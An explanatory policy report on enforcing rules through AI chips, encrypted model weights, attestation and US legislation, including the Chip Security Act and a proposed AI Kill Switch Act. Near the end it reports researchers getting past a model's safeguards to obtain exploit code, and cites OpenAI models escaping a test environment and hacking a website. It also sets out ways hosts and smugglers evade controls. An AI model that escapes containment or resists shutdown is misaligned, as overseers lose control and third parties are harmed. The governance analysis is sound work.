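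Another method needs less computation. It commits to every intermediate value but opens only those along a path through the network. According to the page that reports zkLLM's time, checking takes about 12 milliseconds and the proof is 3.4 megabytes. The guarantee is weaker because the checker sees only a small part of the computation.

All these measurements are for text models. A proof about an image generator would have to cover its filter separately, although a filter that is a neural network could have its own proof.

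### Releasing weights only to approved machines

Attestations and proofs cover only the machines a host chooses to show. A host with readable weights can run a second set of machines without the filter and send its least scrupulous customers to them. The developer can prevent this by keeping the weights unreadable everywhere except on approved machines.

Nvidia has published a design that does this, for developers who want to sell proprietary models to companies that run them on their own premises. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the steps:

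1. The developer packages the serving software, signs it and encrypts the weights. It also writes a policy listing the software and hardware that may receive the decryption key.
2. The customer starts the package in an enclave on its own machine.
3. A verifier sends a fresh random number and collects attestation reports on the main processor, the AI chip and the package.
4. The verifier rejects the machine if it finds unexpected firmware, altered software or a disabled security feature.
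5. If the machine passes, a key manager sends the decryption key into the enclave over an encrypted connection, and the software decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The customer owns the machine but never gets a readable copy of the model, and the developer never sees the customer's prompts. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI already use Nvidia's enclaves to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises.

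Nvidia presents this as a way to protect trade secrets and private data, but it could also enforce a usage restriction. A developer could put a filter in the package, and a customer who removed the filter would change the measurement and receive no key. The customer also couldn't fine-tune away the model's refusals unless the package allowed it. But the developer couldn't look for suspicious patterns across requests or close a user's account, so the package or the customer would have to do this.

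The lock doesn't restrict developers who host their own models, because they have the original, unencrypted weights. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer could either train the model inside an enclave or destroy every unencrypted copy once the encrypted one is ready. Regulators couldn't easily confirm that a developer had destroyed every copy.

#### Licensed disc players

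Nvidia's design, like the licences for disc players, reserves decryption keys for devices that follow the rules. Disc players came with their keys, but in Nvidia's design, as in video streaming, the machine has to request the key, and the key manager can withhold it if the machine's firmware has become unsafe.

The AI developer has more to lose from a single failure, however. A studio could protect its next releases by revoking a player, but a developer can't undo a leak of its model's weights by revoking a machine. On the other hand, a developer selling to businesses may have a few hundred customers, all known by name and under contract, while the studios had to accept anyone who bought a player.

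### OML and permission for each use

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), short for open-access, monetizable and loyal, proposes similar control over models that anyone can download. A user would send the model's owner a code derived from each request, and the owner would return a signed permission for that request only. The model would give useful answers only when it received a valid permission.

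The obvious way to build this is a small program that checks the signature before it runs the model. Anyone with readable weights can delete the check, just as a volunteer could delete the broadcast-flag check from an open-source television receiver. Cheng and colleagues therefore want to tangle the check up with the model's own calculations, so that removing it ruins the model. They consider several ways of protecting it:

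- Scrambling the program adds almost no computing, but offers no guarantee against a skilled attacker.
- An enclave gives strong protection if the hardware is sound. They thought this impractical for large models because AI chips lacked enclaves, but Nvidia's now have them.
- Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, so the user never has readable weights. It also makes the work roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times slower.

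Even a perfect lock would not fully protect the model, because a user can train a copy on its answers. Cheng and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that this is always possible with enough authorised answers, so the owner has to limit their number.

The permission is also a poor way to judge content. If the user sends only a hash of the request, the owner can't tell whether it asks for a picture of a beach or of the neighbour. If the user sends the request itself, the owner can filter it, but the user loses the privacy that was a main reason for running the model at home.

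OML 1.0, the version that was built, doesn't block anything. The owner trains secret question-and-answer pairs, called fingerprints, into the model. Companies that host the model sign a licence, put down a deposit and report every use. Inspectors then send the secret questions to public services, and a service that gives the secret answer without having reported the use loses its deposit. If a host hides 5% of its uses, inspectors who send 100 of these questions will catch it more than 99% of the time.

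About a thousand fingerprints fitted into a model with seven billion weights without much loss of quality, and at least half typically survived ordinary fine-tuning. The method suits commercial hosts that have public services and money at stake, because inspectors can query their models but can't query a model that someone runs privately at home.

### Trusting the chipmaker, the list and the building

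Nvidia issues the chips' identities and runs the service that reports revoked certificates. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* says the company also supplies the approved measurements for its devices. Anyone who stole the signing keys could make a machine without a filter look compliant. A government that doesn't trust Nvidia, or the country where Nvidia is based, has little reason to accept the reports.

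The approved list needs constant upkeep. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which someone runs an old version of the software that still has a known flaw. The measurement is genuine, so the key manager releases the key unless someone has removed that version from the list. Removing it promptly stops the attack but also locks out honest customers who haven't updated, as happened to owners of software players for high-definition discs. The key manager is also vulnerable if it runs in an ordinary cloud account, because an intruder who takes over the administrator's login can rewrite the policy and decrypt the weights.

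Physical access is the biggest problem when the host is the party under suspicion. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks from the design's protections. In 2025, academic researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to defeat major processor makers' enclaves and, in some cases, forge attestations. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed the enclaves to resist such attacks.

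Chipmakers designed enclaves mainly to protect cloud customers from intruders and dishonest administrators. A host that wants to evade a compliance requirement owns the servers and can work on them undisturbed. Ansari therefore rates enclave attestation adequate in only two of the twelve combinations of party and resources, and partial in six.

Some hosts would have much more reason than others to attempt these attacks. A large cloud company would risk its contracts and reputation by tampering with its own servers to run a forbidden image service, and many employees would have to keep quiet about it. The history of disc players suggests that such companies mostly comply. A small host whose whole business is nude pictures of strangers has less to lose, and it could download an open-weight model instead of attacking an enclave.

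## What can an AI chip enforce?

A small host that avoids enclaves by downloading an open-weight model still needs chips to run it, and only a few companies can make advanced ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them would affect few other chips. Several research groups have therefore proposed chips that enforce rules themselves. Software that estimates a chip's location is already in use, but most of the other designs exist only on paper.

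### Location verification

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but a chip sold lawfully in Malaysia can travel on through resellers. Location verification is a check of roughly where a chip is, usually from how quickly it answers a known server. O'Gara and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
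2. The chip signs the number with a private key that no other chip has and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. Other landmarks do the same. Each measurement draws a circle on the map, and the chip must be somewhere inside all of them.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond and has to go out and back, so a chip that replies in 1 ms is at most 100 km away, and one that replies in 20 ms is at most 2,000 km away. The chip is usually much closer than this limit, because cables bend and network equipment adds delays. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows.

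Suppose a company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark server in Singapore. A reply within 10 ms puts the chips within 1,000 km of Singapore, which rules out China. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 ms to reply. If the reply takes 40 ms, the chips could be in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai. A regulator can treat slow replies as failures, but then an honest company with a poor connection fails too.

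A chip can look nearer than it is in two cases. Some systems estimate distance from typical internet delays, which gives a smaller circle than the physical limit, so an owner with a faster, direct private line can make the chip look closer. Radio signals also travel faster than signals in fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond, so the strictly safe limit for a 1 ms reply is 150 km. That is too coarse for a data centre near a border, where O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding satellite signals.

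The private key is a bigger weakness. An owner who extracts it can put it in a device in Kuala Lumpur that answers the landmarks while the real chip runs in Shanghai. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call protecting this key the main security issue. They note that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if governments let them in.

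Location checks are cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari's April 2026 study of chip-level controls, cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has the shielded hardware needed to sign a chip's replies to the landmarks.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can do part of this job, though Nvidia introduced it to help data-centre operators watch for overheating, faults and idle chips. The operator installs a small program on its servers, which sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia has published the program's code and describes the program as read-only, meaning it can't change how a chip works. The service also checks the chips' firmware by attestation, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. On older chips such as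 the H100, an outsider has to trust the operator's software.

Nvidia's technical description doesn't explain how the service checks location. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites a December 2025 Reuters report that the time a chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers can indicate which country the chip is in.

The service was optional at first. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that want official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. They must use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips when the US Commerce Department audits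 them. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites.

Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. Based on O'Gara and colleagues' figures, a leading developer might use about that many to train one model. According to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026), the company has not said when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse.

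The software can't find smuggled chips by itself. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites a TechCrunch report that the software doesn't provide data directly to Nvidia and "cannot unilaterally identify smuggled inventory". World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that the readings go to a platform that Nvidia manages, but are meant to help customers prove their compliance. A smuggler wouldn't install the software. Comparing its records with sales could still help. If a company bought 10,000 chips and only 8,000 appear in the records, an inspector could ask about the other 2,000.

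### The smuggling that checks have to catch

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He blamed the supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who sell machines to data centres and cloud companies. He said the smuggling happened among "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

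Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company. The Wall Street Journal reported that Megaspeed had helped move about $12 billion worth of Nvidia processors to China between March 2024 and June 2025, according to Excélsior's *Nvidia vigilará sus chips en el extranjero para evitar contrabando hacia China*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling. About a month earlier, Huang had said Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips Megaspeed used. At the hearing, he said Nvidia had put the company on a no-sale list after some of Nvidia's inspections were blocked. The Justice Department is investigating.

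In a separate case in March 2026, American prosecutors alleged that an intermediary in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. They said about $510 million of the servers went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, and that the smugglers set up replica servers to fool inspectors. According to Exame, no court has ruled on the charges. On 30 November the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped servers with Blackwell chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, to a customer in Malaysia.

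The replica servers are the best argument for location verification. An inspector counting servers might mistake an empty box for a real one, but an empty box can't sign a random number. Location verification would also expose the Gigabyte servers, since their replies would no longer reach a landmark server in Singapore quickly enough. But both checks need a rule that every chip must answer and a penalty for not answering, and Nvidia has not announced such a policy.

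Chinese companies can also rent chips that never leave the approved country and so would pass every location check. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports of Chinese developers using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. To stop this, the cloud company has to know its customers, so Nvidia has started asking cloud companies for assurances that restricted firms won't use its chips remotely.

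### Offline licensing

Location verification tells a regulator where a chip is but doesn't stop the chip from working. Under offline licensing, a chip works fully only while it holds an unexpired signed permission. O'Gara and colleagues divide the design into a licence, a meter and a throttle:

1. The regulator, or whoever else issues licences, signs one that names a particular chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain amount of work.
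2. The chip checks the signature against a public key that its maker stored in unchangeable memory. It rejects a licence for another chip, or one with an old serial number.
3. A meter on the chip counts its work, for example in clock cycles.
4. When the allowance runs out, the throttle slows the chip or stops it until the owner obtains a new licence.

A smuggler can keep a chip disconnected from the internet, so nobody could reliably send it an "off" signal. A chip that requires a licence slows down unless it receives one, and the owner can load the licence from a memory stick without an internet connection. In one version, described in Ansari's study, an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal speed, so a month's work would take more than eight years.

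Intel already sells server processors with some features locked until the customer buys a licence. Those customers want to keep dealing with Intel, but a smuggler would attack the meter or the throttle. The H100 has counters that could serve as a meter, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults. Ansari considers them the weakest option because people can access them through the firmware. A secure version would need changes to the chip.

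A licensing system also needs a way to decide who should approve the work. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes letting people affected by an AI agent decide how much computing it gets. Supporters and objectors contribute tokens. For each side, the system adds up the square roots of the individual contributions and squares the total. Five supporters who give 4 tokens each score (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100, while one objector who gives 36 scores only 36. The agent would then get a licence to run, with an upper limit set by outside safety tests. The proposal excludes agents that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm. The licence would control how much the agent runs but not what it does.

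### Off-switches throughout the chip

An attacker who can disable a single meter can defeat the licence. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as some of the chip's additions or the routing of data, and works as follows:

1. The block starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on.
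2. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops working.

If even some blocks stop, the chip produces wrong results. An attacker therefore has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, whereas most security systems can be broken through a single weak point. Each licence matches a fresh random number, so old licences don't work.

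Petrie estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, mainly for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would then need fewer than 400 million, or under 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks the estimate is tight once designers add protection against voltage tampering and against attackers who learn secrets from a chip's power use. The second protection matters less because Petrie's main design stores only a public key, with no secret to leak. Even if the protections quadrupled each block's size, 10,000 blocks would use about 2% of the chip's transistors.

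The authoriser's signing key is a larger worry. A thief could use it to unlock every chip that accepts it, and if the authoriser lost all copies, those chips would stop for good. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, splitting control among several parties and using different keys for different batches. Licences would last for days, so an internet failure wouldn't stop a data centre.

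Nobody has published a working prototype, and manufacturers can't add the blocks to existing chips. Petrie has also proposed a quicker firmware version, which uses chips' existing security hardware but is easier to attack.

### Limits on linking chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, while answering a user's question takes far fewer. A chip that could communicate quickly with only a small group of others would be of little use for large-scale training but could still run finished models.

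O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs for limiting how many chips can be connected. In the first, the manufacturer fixes which chips belong to a group, called a pod, and severely limits traffic to anything outside it. In the second, each chip checks the identity of any chip it connects to and refuses connections beyond a maximum number, which a regulator can change. The second design could work by encrypting the traffic and giving the keys only to permitted groups. It also handles broken chips better, which matters because operators of large clusters have to replace them regularly.

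If a model has 100 billion weights and each update takes two bytes per weight, pods must move about 200 gigabytes to share one round of updates. At one gigabyte per second, a limit the US Commerce Department has sought comment on, this takes 200 seconds. Pods that share updates every few seconds, as in ordinary training, would spend nearly all their time waiting for data. An answer to a user is a few kilobytes of text, so the limit would hardly slow it.

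But developers can share updates less often. The INTELLECT-1 project did so every 38 minutes, and at that rate the 200 seconds would add only about 9% to the training time. Developers have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents this way. Ansari quotes another proposal, which describes the long-term value of bandwidth limits as "increasingly questionable". An attacker could also tamper with a few chips and use them as bridges between pods.

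Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic. They think limiting pods to, say, 128 chips would need only minor modifications to existing technology, but they assume that inspectors can enter the data centre and watch the cables. Ansari considers a limit built into the chip itself speculative, partly because nobody has worked out a threshold that blocks large-scale training but allows legitimate scientific computing.

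### FlexHEG, a referee beside the chip

A licence or a link limit enforces one kind of rule. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device called flexHEG that could enforce many. A second processor, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read everything that goes in or out. A sealed enclosure surrounds the chip and the guarantee processor and detects attempts to open it.

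A flexHEG device would work roughly like this:

1. The guarantee processor loads a set of rules, such as a limit on the computing used to train a model. Depending on the arrangement, the chip's owner, a regulator or a group of governments could write the rules.
2. It checks each job against them and blocks any that break them.
3. It signs reports such as "this model used less than the limit", without revealing the exact figure or the data.
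4. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses.
5. The owner has to install an update every three months or so, or the chip stops working.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the design is feasible, but expect early ones to be less secure and to enforce simpler rules. Scher and Thiergart think developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari says the design still needs research and cites an estimate that strong physical security could take several years. These views differ mostly over the enclosure, which has to withstand tampering by an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time.

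No one has published the cost of passing all of a chip's traffic through a second processor. The enclosure would make chips harder to cool and repair. False alarms could also be expensive. If each chip averaged one false alarm every ten years and each alarm blew the chip's fuses, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about 27 working chips a day.

### Ansari's ratings of chip controls

Ansari rated the twenty controls in the April 2026 study on the same four-step scale as in the later study of running models, and took the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. Some controls have different ratings for different versions. These are the ones closest to the chip:

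| Control | Rating | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Location from reply times, in software | Near-term | Keeping the chip's key from its owner |
| Register that tracks each chip from factory to disposal | Near-term | Cooperation between makers, sellers and governments |
| Counting a chip's total work | Requires R&D | Secure meters |
| Off-switches and remote slowing | Requires R&D | No working prototype, and political resistance |
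| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | An enclosure that resists its owner |
| Link limits built into the chip | Speculative | No agreed threshold, and new training methods |
| Several governments jointly approving a training run | Speculative | No prototype |

The controls Ansari lists as deployable now do not require new chips. They include cloud billing records, power monitoring, inspections, export controls and suspending cloud accounts.

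Ansari argues that chip controls don't have to be unbreakable. A company trying to avoid a licence fee will mostly look for flaws in the firmware, and existing security features can make this expensive. A government with a specialist laboratory can edit a chip's circuits, but only one chip at a time, which is impractical for thousands. A more serious risk is that the government secretly alters the design at the factory. Ansari suggests judging controls by whether tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as it does with the seals that nuclear inspectors use.

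### Arithmetic without a purpose

Most of these controls limit where a chip works, how much it does or how long its permission lasts. None of those limits would stop someone from making a sexual image of a neighbour, because a meter on the chip would show about the same totals for that image as for a picture of a beach.

Patterns in a chip's work can reveal the general type of work it is doing. Nvidia's mining limiter relied on this, and Ansari reports that classifiers using measurements such as power use and network traffic recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Researchers haven't tested how well this works when somebody disguises the job. The method also can't tell the two pictures apart, because it identifies only broad types of work and both pictures come from the same type.

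The numbers passing through the chip contain the picture, so a program could in principle reconstruct it and check for nudity. But that program would be another content filter, with the same errors as the filters hosts already use, and it would have to read every customer's private data.

A chip can enforce a content rule indirectly by running only approved code. Under flexHEG, a developer could distribute an encrypted model that runs only on particular devices and with its filter on, much as in Nvidia's design for releasing keys to approved machines. This works only while the weights stay encrypted. A user with a readable copy of an open-weight image model can load it as ordinary data into any program the chip will run.

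That user probably also has an ordinary graphics card. The proposals are mostly for data-centre chips, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that flexHEG could govern only the most advanced AI. Making one sexual image takes very little computing power, so a limit low enough to prevent it would also stop people from playing games.

### Chips that refuse uncertified models

A 2026 forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes closing this gap by making chips refuse to load any model without a safety certificate, which it compares to the certificates that let browsers open encrypted connections to websites. Its author mainly worries about cyberattacks using open-weight models, since nobody monitors a model that runs on its user's own machine. The post suggests putting the check in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips. New chips generally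 need recent versions of CUDA, so their owners couldn't avoid the check by using an older version.

The author questions who would issue the certificates and how they would decide that a model is safe, since researchers have no reliable test for safety. The comparison with websites is weaker than it looks, because a website's certificate shows only that the site controls its address, and fraudulent websites have certificates too.

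One proposed substitute is to certify that a model is the original version its developer published, on the assumption that developers build in reasonable safeguards. This is easy to check with a hash, but the chip would reject every fine-tuned version, including one that a hospital had trained to summarise its own records, as well as copies compressed to fit a smaller computer.

The author would apply the rule only to dangerously powerful models, so that researchers and hobbyists could still adapt smaller ones. The chip would then have to recognise a powerful model even if its user had disguised it, but the driver handles weights as blocks of numbers, just as it handles weather data and game textures. Alternatively, the chip could refuse every program without an approved signature, as iPhones do. That would be much harder to evade, but every scientist and games developer would need permission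 to use the chip.

A commenter argues that the check should be in the chip, as on iPhones, rather than in software. The commenter also cites an expert's view that Nvidia's attestation technology has had little testing and may well contain a flaw, while Apple's has withstood years of attempts to break it. The mining limiter supports the argument for putting the check in the chip, since Nvidia itself released a driver that left the limiter out for some cards.

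The author has built a proof of concept with AMD's security technology, but thinks Nvidia's incentives are the bigger obstacle. If Nvidia added a feature that limits what customers can run, those customers could switch to a competitor. Without a law that covers every manufacturer, Nvidia has little reason to be the first to add one.

### Back doors, leverage and old chips

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the H20 had back doors, and its security chief, David Reber, argued against adding them, citing the Clipper chip as a warning. When Nvidia announced its fleet software that December, it repeated that its chips have no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors.

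Reber objects that attackers could find and use any hidden control. Supporters answer that the controls need not be hidden. Petrie and colleagues want the flexHEG design to be fully open source so that each government can check it. They would also keep the part that destroys a chip separate so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Petrie suggests taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for secret changes. Unlike Clipper's access field, which let outsiders read conversations, an off-switch only needs to count work and check signatures.

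These replies address the fear of secret spying better than the fear of sabotage. Even an off-switch whose design is fully public lets whoever issues the licences stop a country's data centres by withholding them. FlexHEG is riskier in this respect than a simple licence, because its processor reads all the chip's traffic and accepts updates.

Other countries would also worry that Washington could use that power to shut down their hardware during a dispute, since most of the companies that design AI chips are American. They already have a reason to worry, because a US order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for everyone. Ansari contrasts this power with nuclear inspection, where the international agency works with governments' consent and can't shut down their reactors.

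Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several governments to agree before a restriction takes effect, so that no country could impose one alone. The governments would still have to agree on who gets a vote, and nobody has worked out a detailed arrangement.

Some countries might still accept location checks in return for access to American chips. O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable checks would let the United States sell chips to countries it now regards as smuggling risks, instead of extending its export controls to them. Companies there could prove that they still have their chips. Location checks are easier to accept than off-switches because they give Washington information but no way to stop the chips.

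The last objection is that on-chip controls would take years to become widespread. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop full controls, and that the new chips would need another four years to become widespread. If development began in January 2027, the new chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. In the meantime, manufacturers keep selling chips without the controls. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so those older chips become more capable.

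Supporters reply that this is a reason to start early, and to begin with controls that work on existing chips, such as location checks in firmware or software. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would add further controls on chip exports. Off-switches inside the chip can't be added after it is made, so each year of delay means another year's worth of chips without them.

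## What do laws and bills require of AI companies and chipmakers?

Few lawmakers have required AI products to detect forbidden uses. The main exception is the European Union's ban on sexual images of real people. The other laws and bills require simpler functions that work the same way whatever a user asks for, such as providing evidence of a chip's location, allowing a model to be switched off, or marking everything a model produces. The marking laws are already in force. The two main American bills are not in force, though one is close.

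### The Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2025. The original version would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before they were exported or changed hands abroad. Exporters would have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Commerce would also have had to study stronger measures for later, including ways to check what work a chip is doing and to "modify the functionality" of smuggled chips. That study could have led to the meters and off-switches that researchers have proposed.

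The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In June Huizenga offered a longer and more flexible one for the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It no longer insists on location verification. Commerce could accept any of these as a "chip security mechanism":

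- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company or another body that Commerce considers reliable, if an American company keeps continuous control of the chips
- location checks based on reply times, using software or firmware
- any other method that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips

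A data centre could therefore comply without installing any software if Commerce let it rely on auditors. Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, has said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", but the June text doesn't require a tag.

Under a clause in Huizenga's June version, nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location check that needs physical changes to the chip. This is weaker than a ban, because Commerce could still try to require an off-switch under its existing export-control powers, which the bill leaves in place. But the June version drops the study of ways to disable smuggled chips, so the bill no longer includes a step toward such a requirement.

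The June text exempts chips inside the United States and chips that aren't meant for data centres. It applies to chip designers and exporters, but not to a factory that only makes chips to someone else's design. Breaking its rules would violate export-control law. Wilful violations of that law can bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, and civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction. The text has no rules about models, so a chip in an approved country could run any open-weight model.

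#### Gaps in the June text

The June text allows but does not require Commerce's final rule to include a duty to report chips whose location a mechanism fails to confirm.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that the audits are only "periodic". A company that knows when inspectors are coming can move or replace its chips, which is why nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits. The replica servers that prosecutors allege in the American smuggling case support this objection. Commerce could fix this by requiring surprise audits in its rules.

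Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. If the June text became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have until late July 2027 to report to Congress on possible mechanisms, until late September to propose rules and until the end of the year to issue them. Commerce could also waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice, but only if it found that they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its other powers hadn't dealt with competition from foreign chips.

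#### Progress in Congress

By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators then had to agree on one text. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott became the last leader to approve attaching the Chip Security Act and two related bills to it, according to the reporter Maggie Eastland, whose sources said the bills had changed minimally. As of 4 December, congressional leaders hadn't released the final package and neither chamber had passed it, so the Chip Security Act was not law and its June text was the best public guide to its contents.

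Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but individual measures can still be removed from it. Eastland reports that Nvidia, with White House backing, led a lobbying effort in 2025 to remove an earlier chip measure from that year's bill. This year's bill also faces unrelated disputes. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reports that twelve senators want to remove provisions on defence cooperation with Israel.

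Nvidia belongs to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia will now require neoclouds abroad to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which could probably count as a location check under the June text if the Commerce Department were satisfied that operators couldn't falsify its readings.

### The rule on overseas data centres

The Chip Security Act would not stop a Chinese developer from renting chips in Malaysia, because the chips would stay where they are supposed to be. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to address this loophole, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Eastland describes the rule as a first step towards keeping Chinese companies away from chip clusters that could train advanced models. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills attached to the defence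 package alongside the Chip Security Act, also contains provisions against remote access.

Cloud companies would have to enforce this kind of rule by checking their customers, and a Chinese developer could try to get around it by renting through a company registered elsewhere. On 23 November Commerce also added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, including Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the smuggling allegations. American exporters generally need a licence to supply companies on that list.

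### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known case of the US government using export controls to restrict particular AI models that were already in use.

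Export controls can apply inside the United States because the law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its other models stayed available.

The government acted after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to find flaws in software. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs* reports that in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same flaws. If so, the suspension denied attackers very little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic stood to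 benefit from that finding, but other companies could check it by running the same tests.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Besides adding the new filter, the company had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models. It also promised the government earlier access to models that could affect national security and more information about attempts to bypass its filters, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

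The order worked as a shutdown because Anthropic controlled access to both models. Users reached them through Anthropic's own services or a few large cloud companies, so Anthropic could cut everyone off without touching their computers. It was also an American company with a great deal to lose, and it obeyed within hours while publicly disagreeing. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order could have stopped new downloads from its website and access through its own services, but people who already had copies could have kept using them.

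The speed of the action made it less precise. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software also lost access to it, including those with only American staff. Anthropic said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in a statute. The letter Anthropic received gave no details of the security concern.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

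On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would create such a statute. Lieu's office complains in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against the two Claude models. It also cites an incident OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier, in which the company's models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

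The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules requiring large AI companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The department would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill lets the department decide whether companies must be able to throttle a model, although its sponsors present this as a requirement.

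Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which has to happen outside structured testing and fall into one of these groups:

- somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down
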